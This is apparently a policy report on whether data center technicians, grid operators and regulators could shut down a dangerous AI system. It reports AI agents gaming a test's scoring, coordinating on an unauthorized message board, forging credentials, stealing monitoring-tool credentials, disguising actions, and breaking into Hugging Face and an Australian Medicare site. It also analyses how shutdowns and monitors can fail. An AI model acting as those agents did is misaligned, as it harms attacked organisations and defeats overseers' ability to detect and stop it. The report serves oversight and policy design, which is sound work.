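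Modules would make the work easier for robots too, because pulling out a standard part is simpler than finding and fixing a fault inside it. But companies were still planning to use people. In March 2026, Oracle expected to hire nearly 8,000 for its AI data centers in four states. Donnellan and colleagues asked operators about six uses of AI, none of which involved a robot handling equipment. Robots could still weaken the staff's position without taking over every task. If they did the routine replacements, a contractor could visit once a week to do the rest.

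Ascierto expected the people who visited small, unstaffed data centers to be trained mainly to follow directions reliably from remote experts, who would analyze the data. This is more troubling than a building with no workers at all, because it closely resembles Cotra's picture of workers who take instructions from an AI system through earpieces. A company would only need to replace the remote expert with an AI system, and the worker might not notice the difference.

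### What one person can switch off

The technicians Ascierto describes are already trained to switch and isolate equipment, so they have much of the skill that a shutdown requires. A shutdown is still difficult because engineers design data centers to keep working when any one piece of equipment is switched off.

Electricity usually comes from the grid. If the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply, essentially a bank of batteries, carries the load until backup generators start and a transfer switch connects them. Many servers also have two power cords fed by separate paths. In a Tier III data center, staff can take equipment out of service for maintenance without stopping the computers. A technician trying to shut down servers there might therefore have to open the matching breakers on both paths.

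An emergency power-off control avoids this problem by cutting both paths at once, but it covers one room at most. The Abilene campus has eight buildings totaling up to about 4 million square feet, so one person could not quickly shut it down by going from room to room.

Staff or the grid operator can disconnect the whole site from the grid, but this may only start the backup generators. To shut the site down this way, staff would also have to keep the generators from starting and wait for the batteries to run down. Some AI sites also have their own power plants. The jobs expected at Abilene include turbine plant operators, who could be as important to a shutdown as anyone in the computer rooms.

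Interrupting the cooling can also stop a site's entire service, even when its customers badly want it to continue. In late 2025 a mistake during cooling system maintenance caused a chiller failure at a CyrusOne data center used by CME, a financial exchange company. The outage lasted 11 hours and disrupted trading around the world, according to *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026). Shutting off the cooling deliberately would be worse than cutting the power, because the machines would keep running as they overheated and the damage could be expensive.

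Cutting the network cables would end service to customers and prevent a system from using those cables to copy itself elsewhere. But the computers would keep running, and a training run contained within the site might continue. The cut could also disconnect the remote operations center, leaving only the people in the building able to take further action.

None of these actions is permanent. Unless the equipment is damaged, the company can send someone else to close the breakers. A person on site can interrupt operations temporarily, but someone with more authority has to decide what to do in that time.

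The cost of an outage might also deter her. In the 2026 survey, 71 percent of operators who had recently suffered a significant outage said their worst one cost $100,000 or more, and 19 percent said it cost over $1 million. Stopping a training run may be easier to justify than stopping a service that hospitals or banks use. Training runs already stop and restart repeatedly because components fail, although a major power or cooling failure can still waste a lot of work.

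### If everyone walked out

Suppose that the staff of a large AI cluster left and nobody replaced them. The machines would keep running at first and then gradually fail. Uptime Institute's analysts write that the frequency and causes of failures at large AI sites are not yet well understood, so any calculation is rough. AI Impacts' estimate that chips last five to seven years gives a starting point. If chips of mixed ages fail at a steady rate and last *L* years on average, the share lost after *t* years is:

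1 − e^(−t/L)

If its chips lasted seven years on average, the cluster would lose about 1.2 percent of them in a month and 13 percent in a year.

The loss would be much larger if one failed chip put a whole server out of use. A server with eight chips would then fail eight times as often as a single chip. The table shows both cases.

| | Average chip life | Capacity lost in a month | Capacity lost in a year |
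|---|---|---|---|
| Only the failed chip stops | 7 years | 1.2% | 13% |
| Only the failed chip stops | 5 years | 1.7% | 18% |
| The whole eight-chip server stops | 7 years | 9% | 68% |
| The whole eight-chip server stops | 5 years | 12% | 80% |

The real figure could well fall between these cases, depending on how well the software works around broken parts. The calculation leaves out failures in cables, network switches and power supplies, which would speed up the decline, and spare machines, which would slow it. New chips also might not fail at a steady rate, since some break early and others last until they wear out.

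Even in the worst case, about 88 percent of the cluster would still be running after a month, so a walk-out would do almost nothing to stop an AI system that was doing harm that day. It would work better as pressure on a company, which would see its investment decay and have to find replacements, though finding them might not be very hard. Contractors do much of the maintenance, and they would have to join the walk-out too.

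A cooling or power fault could stop the cluster's work much sooner. A server rack drawing 50 kilowatts gives off enough heat to warm 30 cubic meters of air by more than 1°C every second. In a real room, the equipment, pipes and walls absorb much of that heat, and machines normally shut themselves down before they are ruined. Even so, the time available is closer to minutes than months.

In the 2026 survey, 47 percent of operators said their organization had had an outage with some impact in the past three years, even with staff to prevent and repair such faults. If the staff walked out, the first serious fault might go unrepaired and shut the site down suddenly, on a date nobody had chosen.

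### Models that run at many sites

A large AI company usually needs to keep its service available when one data center fails. Donnellan and colleagues describe how operators do this by spreading active work across several locations. This protects the service equally well from a fire, a power cut, or a technician who deliberately turns off a building.

Suppose ten equal sites serve a model, each running at 80 percent of capacity. If one site stops, the other nine can take over its work by running at about 89 percent, and customers might notice nothing. If two stop, the remaining eight have to run at full capacity. Only the loss of a third would force the company to turn customers away or slow the service. Staff at three sites would have to act at about the same time to cause even that disruption, and the model would still be running at the other seven.

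With fewer sites, each crew has more influence. If four equal sites each ran at 80 percent of capacity and one shut down, the other three would have to run at 107 percent to carry the same load.

Training a new model can depend much more on one place than running existing models does. Richland Parish will house Hyperion, Meta's largest AI training cluster. A shutdown there could halt work that would be hard to move quickly, but it would not stop earlier models from running elsewhere. The staff of a training site may therefore have real power over what a company builds next, though very little over the systems it already sells.

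### The operators' case for fewer people

Staffing is often one of a data center's largest operating costs. More than half of operators in the 2026 survey also had difficulty filling open jobs. A rule that required more people on every shift would raise staffing costs and make hiring harder.

Operators can also argue that people cause outages. In the *Annual outage analysis 2026*, 92 percent of respondents who answered a question about serious outages in the past three years said human error had contributed at least slightly. About three in ten called it a major contributor. The most common form of error, which 59 percent named, was data center staff failing to follow procedures.

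These are good reasons to train staff better and keep unqualified people away from the equipment, but weaker reasons to run the building without staff. The 92 percent includes outages in which human error played only a minor part, and a remote programmer can make a mistake as easily as a technician in the room. Of the ten severe outages in 2025 that Donnellan and colleagues list, four came from software or configuration errors and three from cyberattacks. Only two began while someone was working on the physical equipment: the CME cooling failure and a fire at a South Korean government facility, which started when a battery overheated during its removal. Some respondents also blamed outages on having too few staff.

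The share of operators who expected AI to reduce the risk of human error fell by 11 percentage points in a year, to 40 percent. The operator of Ascierto's very large site hoped to reduce its staff over time but expected always to need some people there around the clock, because its customer contracts required reliable service.

That commercial need may keep a few people in these buildings for years without any law, but it will not preserve their ability to shut the machines down. Donnellan and colleagues recommend designing systems that limit the effects of human mistakes. This is sound advice for preventing outages, but like reactor protections against human error, such designs could also hinder a deliberate shutdown. A technician who needs a second approval to cut the power has less control over a shutdown, even though she is still on duty.

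## Who runs chip fabs and power plants

A data center's staff can interrupt its work for a while, but the data center also depends on people elsewhere for chips and electricity. Fab workers can influence AI systems only slowly, while grid operators can act much faster. A 2025 Texas law gives grid operators several ways to make large data centers stop drawing power, although a data center with its own generators may be able to keep running.

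### What people still do in a fab

Fabs automated most of their routine work long ago. Vehicles on ceiling tracks carry sealed pods of wafers, the thin silicon discs that become chips, from machine to machine. Dispatching software selects the next batch for each machine. Process control software measures the results of one step and adjusts the settings to correct small errors.

Technicians still clean the machines, replace worn parts and realign them. When a batch comes out badly, engineers must find which of several hundred steps went wrong. The machines' suppliers also send field engineers to do much of the difficult repair work. Automation has left people the difficult tasks, as Bainbridge predicted.

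A minimum-staffing rule like the one for reactors would fit a fab poorly. An inspector could count the people on the factory floor at night, but the most essential person might work for a supplier and be at home. The law would also have to cover suppliers, many of which are in other countries.

Stopping a fab would first slow AI companies' growth. A company that planned to double its computing power in a year would quickly fall behind schedule. But if its existing chips failed at a steady rate and lasted five to seven years on average, half would still work after about three and a half to five years. A long stoppage would also cut off chips for phones and ordinary computers, which would make it hard for the workers to keep public support.

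### Power plants with few people or none

Many power plants already run with nobody on site. Utilities control hydroelectric stations remotely and send crews out for inspections and repairs. They can also start some gas turbines remotely, though large gas plants usually keep a small crew. Nuclear plants are the exception, with licensed operators on every shift.

Federal reliability rules also require little of most plant staff. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the power grid. Dahlgren, a specialist in those standards, writes that only a handful of them require training, particularly for companies that operate generators. One that took effect in April 2021 covers plant staff who control a generator in real time and can receive instructions from the grid's operators. The required training deals with the systems that protect equipment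 against faults, a small part of what a reactor operator has to learn.

The crew of a single power plant usually can't stop a grid-connected data center, because other plants make up the lost power. A crew has much more influence if its plant is the data center's only source of power. The turbine operators expected at Abilene might be in that position. But the data center's owner may employ them or hire the firm that does, in which case they would face the same pressure to keep the machines running as its technicians.

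### The people who can cut off customers

Grid operators answer to neither the data center nor the power plant. They have to keep supply and demand equal from moment to moment. If demand threatens to exceed supply, they can order *load shedding*, which means cutting off some customers to prevent a wider blackout.

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires three kinds of organization to fill their real-time control positions with operators who hold a valid NERC certificate: those that balance supply and demand, those that operate the high-voltage lines, and those that oversee reliability across a wider region. All three must also have operators competent in emergency operations. Someone without a certificate may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who remains responsible for it.

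Unlike the NRC's staffing table, the standard does not set a minimum number of operators. But a certified person must staff each control position, and failing to do so always counts as a severe violation. Auditors check certificates, work schedules and logs, all of which could be in order even if an operator was asleep on shift, as at Peach Bottom.

A companion standard, NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, requires a systematic training program for these operators. Investigators of the August 14, 2003, blackout had recommended better training and certification. They criticized the failure to declare an emergency before events moved too fast for operators to control.

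Grid operators have two advantages over a night crew in a data center. They balance the grid all day, so they are less likely to lose their skills. They also don't work for the AI company, so it can't promote or fire them based on whether they turn off its machines.

### Senate Bill 6

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. A state rule, *Load Shedding, Curtailments, and Redispatch*, already required it to direct emergency load shedding without discriminating between customers. Senate Bill 6, which took effect on June 20, 2025, gave it additional powers over the largest customers.

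The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* required the Public Utility Commission of Texas to set connection standards for new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, or above a lower threshold if the commission finds one necessary. A megawatt serves about 250 homes at peak demand, according to ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026), so 75 megawatts would serve roughly 19,000.

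The law provides four ways to reduce a large customer's demand:

| Method | Who it covers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Backup order | Sites covered by the connection standards whose backup generators can meet at least half their demand | The customer must start the generators or cut its use |
| Load shedding | Most customers connected directly to high-voltage lines after December 31, 2025 | The utility can curtail them along with other customers |
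| Co-location conditions | New large sites that share a grid connection with an existing power plant | The commission can require cuts as a condition of approval |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 megawatts | They cut their use after at least 24 hours' notice |

ERCOT can issue a backup order only after it has used nearly all the emergency help it can buy on the market. It gives the order to the local utility, which passes it to the customer, so the data center's own staff may have to carry it out. They can comply without shutting down any computers.

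The load-shedding provision comes closest to an off-switch outside the AI company's control. Before connecting a new customer, the utility must have a plan for curtailing it and install any equipment the plan needs. The 75-megawatt threshold does not appear in this part of the law. Law firm Butler Snow's summary, *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, interprets the provision as covering all non-critical customers that take power at transmission voltage and connected after the cutoff date. The statute leaves the method of curtailment to the utility's plan. The utility might open a breaker itself or send a signal that the customer's staff must obey, and only the breaker would work if the staff refused.

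The utility must also confer with the customer, as far as feasible, to coordinate the cut. This is sensible in a power shortage because it lets the customer shut down its machines in order. But if the utility were cutting power because of an AI system that might resist, conferring with the customer could warn the system.

### Thirty minutes at Goodnight

The commission tested how far these powers go in a case about Goodnight, a 265.5-megawatt wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, wanted to build a second AI data center beside the wind farm in partnership with Google, which would use 260 megawatts. The commission had already approved the first, a 265-megawatt data center, on condition that it could stop drawing power within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction.

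ERCOT wanted the second data center to accept the same condition. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), the companies called this double-counting, because the two sites would together have to give up about 525 megawatts to free the output of a wind farm half that size. The commission sided with ERCOT in July 2026. If the wind farm is producing 200 megawatts when an emergency begins and only the first data center stops, the second can use all 200, so both have to stop for the power to reach the public grid.

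Crusoe also argued that shutting down in 30 minutes would damage hardware and could lose data. Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co-location test case* reports the company's claim that an AI data center can't respond that fast. The commission replied that the grid's needs came first and that Crusoe had accepted the risk in exchange for a quicker connection. Crusoe had a financial interest in the argument, but some of the damage could be real. AI companies would probably raise the same objection to any shutdown rule. The Texas decision is a useful precedent because the regulator required shutdowns even though they could cause damage.

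A shutdown rule could borrow other features of the order. The data center gets no compensation for stopping. The obligation belongs to the site, so it binds any later owner. That mattered because Crusoe had transferred the project to another company before the commission ruled. The order also requires a review after three to five years, when the commission could extend, change or drop the conditions. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, suggests that the order could become a template for other large sites.

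Under ERCOT's procedure for using this authority, its control room first sends a notice asking the data center and the power plant to get ready. If conditions get worse, it sends an instruction, and both have 30 minutes to comply. A third message tells them they can return to normal. In the Goodnight case, the commission added that ERCOT should give at least 60 minutes' warning "when practicable". The warning and the time to comply would total about an hour and a half, which is fast for a power company, but an AI system trying to copy itself elsewhere could do a great deal in that time.

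### Data centers that keep running

The main weakness of the Texas law as a way to stop AI is that it controls only grid electricity, and a data center can get power elsewhere. ERCOT's instruction lets a data center either reduce its use or switch to backup generation. Both help equally in a power shortage, but only reducing use stops any computing, and an AI company with enough generators and fuel would have strong reason to switch to backup instead.

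Repeated curtailment could also push companies off the grid. White & Case suggest that the 30-minute rule could encourage long-lasting batteries and *islanded* sites, which generate their own power and have no grid connection. The wider Goodnight site already has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction, about 1.8 times what the two data centers beside the wind farm would use together. The turbines belong to a different phase of the project, so they may never power those buildings. But ERCOT could not disconnect a data center that ran entirely on such turbines. Stopping it from outside would mean cutting off its gas, which different people would have to do under different laws.

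In 2026, Texas restricted islanded sites, but only those that had not yet opened. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect to the grid, and ERCOT immediately paused approvals to switch on new ones of 75 megawatts or more. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audit was complete. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) notes that the permit pause affected developers who had expected to avoid the audit by staying off the grid.

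The permit pause lasted about eight weeks. The agency was issuing permits again by November 16, while the pause on grid connections was apparently still in force at the end of that month, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A state can hold up a whole industry's construction at short notice when it has the political will. The pauses did not shut down any data center already running, and their stated purpose was to gather information about matters such as water and power use.

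### Cutting off many sites at once

Even where grid operators can disconnect a data center, they might not be able to disconnect many at once without causing other problems. Data centers often switch to batteries when grid voltage briefly drops. If several large ones switch at the same moment, the grid suddenly has more power than it can use, which can be as dangerous as having too little.

Texas regulators approved ride-through rules for data centers in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). Ride-through means staying connected during a short disturbance instead of dropping off. A commission staff member wrote that each new large computing site adds to the concern. The rules make sense for the grid, but they also mean regulators now want these sites to be harder to knock offline by accident.

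Shutting down a model that runs at ten sites might require grid operators to cut power to all ten. They would have to do it in stages, or reduce the output of power plants at the same time, to avoid blacking out other customers. Operators are trained to manage such changes, and an improvised shutdown could fail badly, so there is good reason to involve them in planning any large one.

### Outside Texas

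Other US grid operators have less power to single out data centers. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for Chicago and much of the Midwest and East Coast, proposed that large new users either secure extra power or risk being cut off first in an emergency. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) blocked this part of the plan and ruled that the states should decide which customers to cut off first, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC commissioner David Rosner said that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, and he urged the states to write clear rules.

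PJM's registry of large users started on October 12, 2026. A list of the biggest data centers' locations would help anyone who later had to shut some of them down.

In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM, to justify their rules for large electricity users or propose new ones. All six have filed proposals, but they differ on when operators may curtail these customers' power, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). A company that disliked one region's terms could build in another.

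The Texas powers may not be entirely secure either. The Post-Register's *Abbott announces actions protecting residents from Data Center costs* reports that state regulators asked the legislature to clarify their authority to set further reliability requirements for data centers. DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026) reports that the commission also softened its connection standards in September 2026, dropping a non-refundable fee and extending deadlines. Neither change concerns emergency cuts, but both show that the industry can win concessions.

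### An emergency of the wrong kind

On the five-part test, a certified grid operator does well on being present, alert and able to act. The third question is harder because the operator's screens show how much power a data center draws, but not what its computers are doing with it.

The operator would also need a legal reason to act. Senate Bill 6 and related rules allow forced cuts to protect the electricity supply. If someone phoned ERCOT's control room to report an out-of-control AI system while the grid had plenty of power, the operator would have no clear authority under these rules to disconnect the building.

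## Whether site staff would know when to stop an AI system

Someone who can cut a data center's power also has to know when to do it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The main attack lasted about three days, and the accounts both companies published make it possible to work out what a data center's staff could have noticed.

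### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to see the agents' full ability. Some of the tasks were apparently impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it.

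The table combines the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff | Something was scanning the internal network | Traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI's responders | An internal software service had crashed, and agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline; testing resumed on July 7 |
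| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI | – | The agents attacked Hugging Face |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face | Its software connected several security signals | Shut out the intruder and announced the break-in |
| July 19 | OpenAI's responders | Unusual requests involving internal accounts | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | OpenAI's responders | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and established the link |

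Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose model had attacked it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI publicly named its models as the source on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

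The on-call staff investigated an alert and correctly found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and a route through the network. On June 27, they advised that the test did not need to stop. This was an understandable mistake, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

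The July 19 alert came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The hour may have slowed the response. Before anyone began stopping the tests, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI then took until July 29 to find and shut down the last known version of the model family involved, although it owned the models and could search its own systems.

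OpenAI is almost the only source for what its staff knew and when. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. But the company's account includes embarrassing details, and its dates are consistent with Hugging Face's disclosure, so the order of events it gives is probably right.

### The Medicare break-in

An earlier incident took much longer to discover. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, almost eight weeks later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company found it in a review of billions of past agent runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains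 that the company had started looking for misbehavior after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI notified the Australian government of the break-in on September 10 by emailing an address for public security tips. Staff found the message about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

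The harm was small. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. But neither the organization that ran the agent nor the one it broke into noticed the intrusion at the time, though both had far better evidence than site staff would have had.

### What a technician could have seen

A technician in a data hall, the room that houses the servers, can see temperatures, power use and hardware faults. A chip draws power and gives off heat whether the model running on it is attacking a company or doing the exercise its developer set. An experienced technician might be able to tell from the pattern of power use that a cluster was training a model, or that a supposedly idle room was busy. Neither inference would have helped in July, because OpenAI had started the tests itself and expected the machines to be busy.

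Network traffic volume would have been little help either. One private dataset that the agents downloaded was 731 megabytes, which a single 10-gigabit connection can carry in about 0.6 seconds. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the message board. Even if a technician had known which racks were running the test, those racks would have been running both agents that were attacking Hugging Face and agents that were not.

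Site staff usually cannot see what customers run on their machines. In buildings with several tenants, customers often lock their servers in cages, and cloud companies encrypt data and restrict which employees can read it. These restrictions help prevent technicians from stealing hospital records or valuable AI models. Part of the system that the agents took over at OpenAI ran on a public cloud, so the people closest to those machines may have worked for a different company.

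Even with access to the records, nobody working a night shift in a data hall could have done the analysis that Wijk and colleagues did. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use, which is hard to reconcile fully with that figure.

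Site staff can more easily notice an AI system that needs physical help. They might receive a work order to connect a cable that isn't on any plan, or find that a server they switched off has started again. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need physical help.

### No agreed limits

A reactor operator monitors quantities such as pressure against setpoints agreed in advance. AI companies can count some things, such as blocked attempts to reach the internet or messages between agents, but it is much harder to say what count is dangerous. OpenAI trains its models to work together, so messages between agents often mean the system is working properly.

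A simple count can also hide worsening behavior. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the main model in the attack. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed fairly constant during training, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. A gauge showing only the overall rate could have falsely reassured staff, much as the high water level in the pressurizer reassured the crew at Three Mile Island.

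### How often an alarm would be real

Suppose that someone builds a fairly good alarm anyway and puts it in front of the night crew. Assume that a real emergency happens on one shift in 10,000. The alarm sounds in 90 percent of real emergencies, and it also sounds falsely on 1 percent of ordinary shifts. Over 10,000 shifts, it will sound 0.9 times on average for a real emergency and about 100 times for nothing. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore:

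0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.009

About 1 in 112 alarms would be real. With three shifts a day, one real emergency in 10,000 shifts is about one every nine years, while the site would have about 11 false alarms a year. A technician on one of five rotating crews would hear about two of those false alarms a year, and would work an average of 46 years before a real emergency happened on one of her shifts. Because nearly every alarm she heard would be false, her experience would teach her to ignore them.

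The figures are invented, and nobody knows the true rate of emergencies. But the result holds whenever real events are much rarer than false alarms. The table shows how much a better alarm would help if the rate of emergencies stayed the same.

| Alarm | Real emergencies it catches | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, false on 1% of shifts | 90% | 0.9% |
| One alarm, false on 0.1% of shifts | 90% | 8% |
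| Two independent alarms, each false on 1% of shifts, and both must sound | 81% | 45% |

Requiring two alarms to agree makes each warning about 50 times more believable, but it raises the share of emergencies missed from 10 percent to 19 percent. As with two human watchers, the gain is smaller if the alarms tend to fail together, which is likely if both rely on the same logs.

A 1-in-112 chance of a real emergency might still justify stopping. If each stop costs $100,000, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile on average if it prevents more than about $11 million of damage in a real emergency. An attack on a bank or a hospital network could easily cause that much damage. If each stop costs $1 million, the threshold rises to about $112 million. Cheap, narrow stops are therefore very valuable, but a technician with a circuit breaker can't make them. OpenAI is developing tools that would let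 its responders halt tests by type of workload, agent or task without affecting anything else.

### Deciding in advance

With written stop criteria, the person on duty would not have to do this arithmetic under pressure. OpenAI has adopted something close to such a criterion for its own responders. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

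Automatic termination puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the AI system running, as the NRC does when a company wants to restart a reactor after a serious earthquake. It would also work if the operator were asleep, since the system would stop when no one responded.

But the 30-minute rule might not have changed the decision of June 27. The on-call staff knew that the alert was real and that the agents were scanning the network and leaving one another messages, but they judged this acceptable. To stop the test, they would have needed a rule that made those actions grounds for a stop regardless of the staff's own judgment. OpenAI says it is developing such rules, with triggers that include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents.

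Thirty minutes may also be too long. On July 11, agents uploaded a file that exposed working credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, and 29 minutes later they were sharing them. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the attack closely when it made this claim. The monitoring's value also depends on how often it raises false alarms and whether it recognizes the next attack, which may look different.

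Site staff could not use most of these criteria because they cannot see agents coordinating. They would need a signal from a monitor that can detect it. Ideally, that monitor would be independent of both the AI system and the company's main network, because the July 19 agents had obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that was supposed to catch them.

Victims can also provide independent evidence. Hugging Face caught the break-in before OpenAI did and found OpenAI's server name during its investigation. If Hugging Face had known whom to call, and someone at OpenAI had been ready to answer, the two companies might have made the connection days earlier. The Australian email shows how badly things can go when a warning arrives in an ordinary inbox. Any channel that might carry a warning about an AI system needs staff on duty at both ends at all hours.

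Staff who follow the criteria also need protection. With the alarm in the example, a technician who stopped the machines every time it sounded would be wrong 111 times out of 112. Few people would stop them a second time if their employer could fire them or sue them for the cost. A law could protect anyone who stops a system in good faith under a written criterion, even if the emergency turns out to be false. The law should not cover someone who cuts the power because of a grudge or a private theory about AI, so staff would have to record which criterion applied and report the stop at once. However, this limit would also exclude a technician who correctly sensed a danger that no criterion described.

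### Carrying out orders

Site staff may not need to diagnose anything. A technician who can quickly carry out a verified order can leave the judgment to people who can read the system's records. The third question of the five-part test then becomes whether she can recognize a genuine order, which is far easier than recognizing a misbehaving AI system. The fifth also becomes easier, because someone else is accountable for the decision.

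This is a more realistic job for most site staff than guarding against AI on their own judgment, but it depends on orders that an AI system cannot fake. During the July incident, agents forged administrator credentials that OpenAI's software accepted, and software can now imitate a manager's voice on the telephone. A site could require the technician to call back on a number she already has, or to check a code kept on paper. Canceling a stop should require at least as much proof as ordering one, because a forged cancellation could leave a dangerous system running, while a forged stop order causes an outage.

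The order must also name the right buildings. An outside authority would probably take even longer than OpenAI did to find them, unless companies had to keep a current record of where each model ran.

A fast site crew would save time only after someone had decided to stop the system. During the attack of July 11 to 13, even a perfectly trained crew would have had no order to act on, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. On July 19, nearly all of the five-and-a-half-hour delay came before the order, so a crew that could cut the power in five minutes would have made little difference.

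OpenAI describes stopping the agents through software, without opening a breaker. Site staff would matter most if the software failed. Their power readings cannot show what a model is doing, but they can show whether a room full of machines is still working hard. A written rule could require the technician to cut the power if the company had tried to halt everything in a room and the power draw had not fallen after ten minutes. Engineers could measure the normal drop beforehand, so that the technician had an agreed numerical limit, as a reactor operator does. The check would work best in rooms that run only one company's models. It could miss a small job that kept running after the rest had stopped, so a low reading would not prove that the system was off.

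Drills could test the whole shutdown process, from the decision to stop through to switching off the last machine. A company might shut down one room of a training cluster twice a year, at night and without warning the crew, and record how long each step took. The first drill would probably reveal problems such as an old telephone number or a mislabeled breaker. Some drills should use a forged order to see whether staff refuse it. Drills on live equipment cost money and occasionally break things, but a company cannot know how long a shutdown takes until it has carried one out.

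Staff who act only on orders would not stop an AI system if the order never arrived. The company might hesitate because of the cost, or the system might cut the connection. A rule could require staff to begin a shutdown after losing contact for a fixed time, much as OpenAI plans to end tests when nobody responds to an alert. But communications also fail for ordinary reasons, so a ten-minute limit would cause many needless shutdowns, while a six-hour limit would give an AI system six hours to act before staff began to shut it down.

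An outside authority could order the AI system stopped if the company would not. It would need its own access to the monitoring, since in July even Hugging Face, the target, could not tell whose agents had attacked it. It would also need the legal power to give the order, which Texas grid operators have only when the electricity supply is in danger.

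## What a staffing rule for AI facilities would have to contain

In 2026, legislators in the US and Britain proposed laws that would let a government order a company to shut down a dangerous AI system even when the electricity supply was not at risk, but neither proposal would require anyone to be present at the facility.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House on July 23, two days after OpenAI publicly said its models were connected to the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

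The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and after determining that one of these had happened:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
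- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The order would have to be proportionate and could range from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At $7.3 billion a year, the larger penalty would ruin a company that earned $500 million from its system, but a company that earned much more than $7.3 billion could pay it and keep the system running.

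The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no direct access to the company's servers. Officials would check compliance afterwards, perhaps by inspecting the site, and this inspection is the only step in the bill that might bring anyone to a data center. A company could meet its obligations with one engineer working from home, and the bill does not require anyone to be on duty to receive the order.

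The triggers also exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would apparently not count, because that attack began in a test. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment. But the government should not have to win that argument during an attack in order to use its shutdown power.

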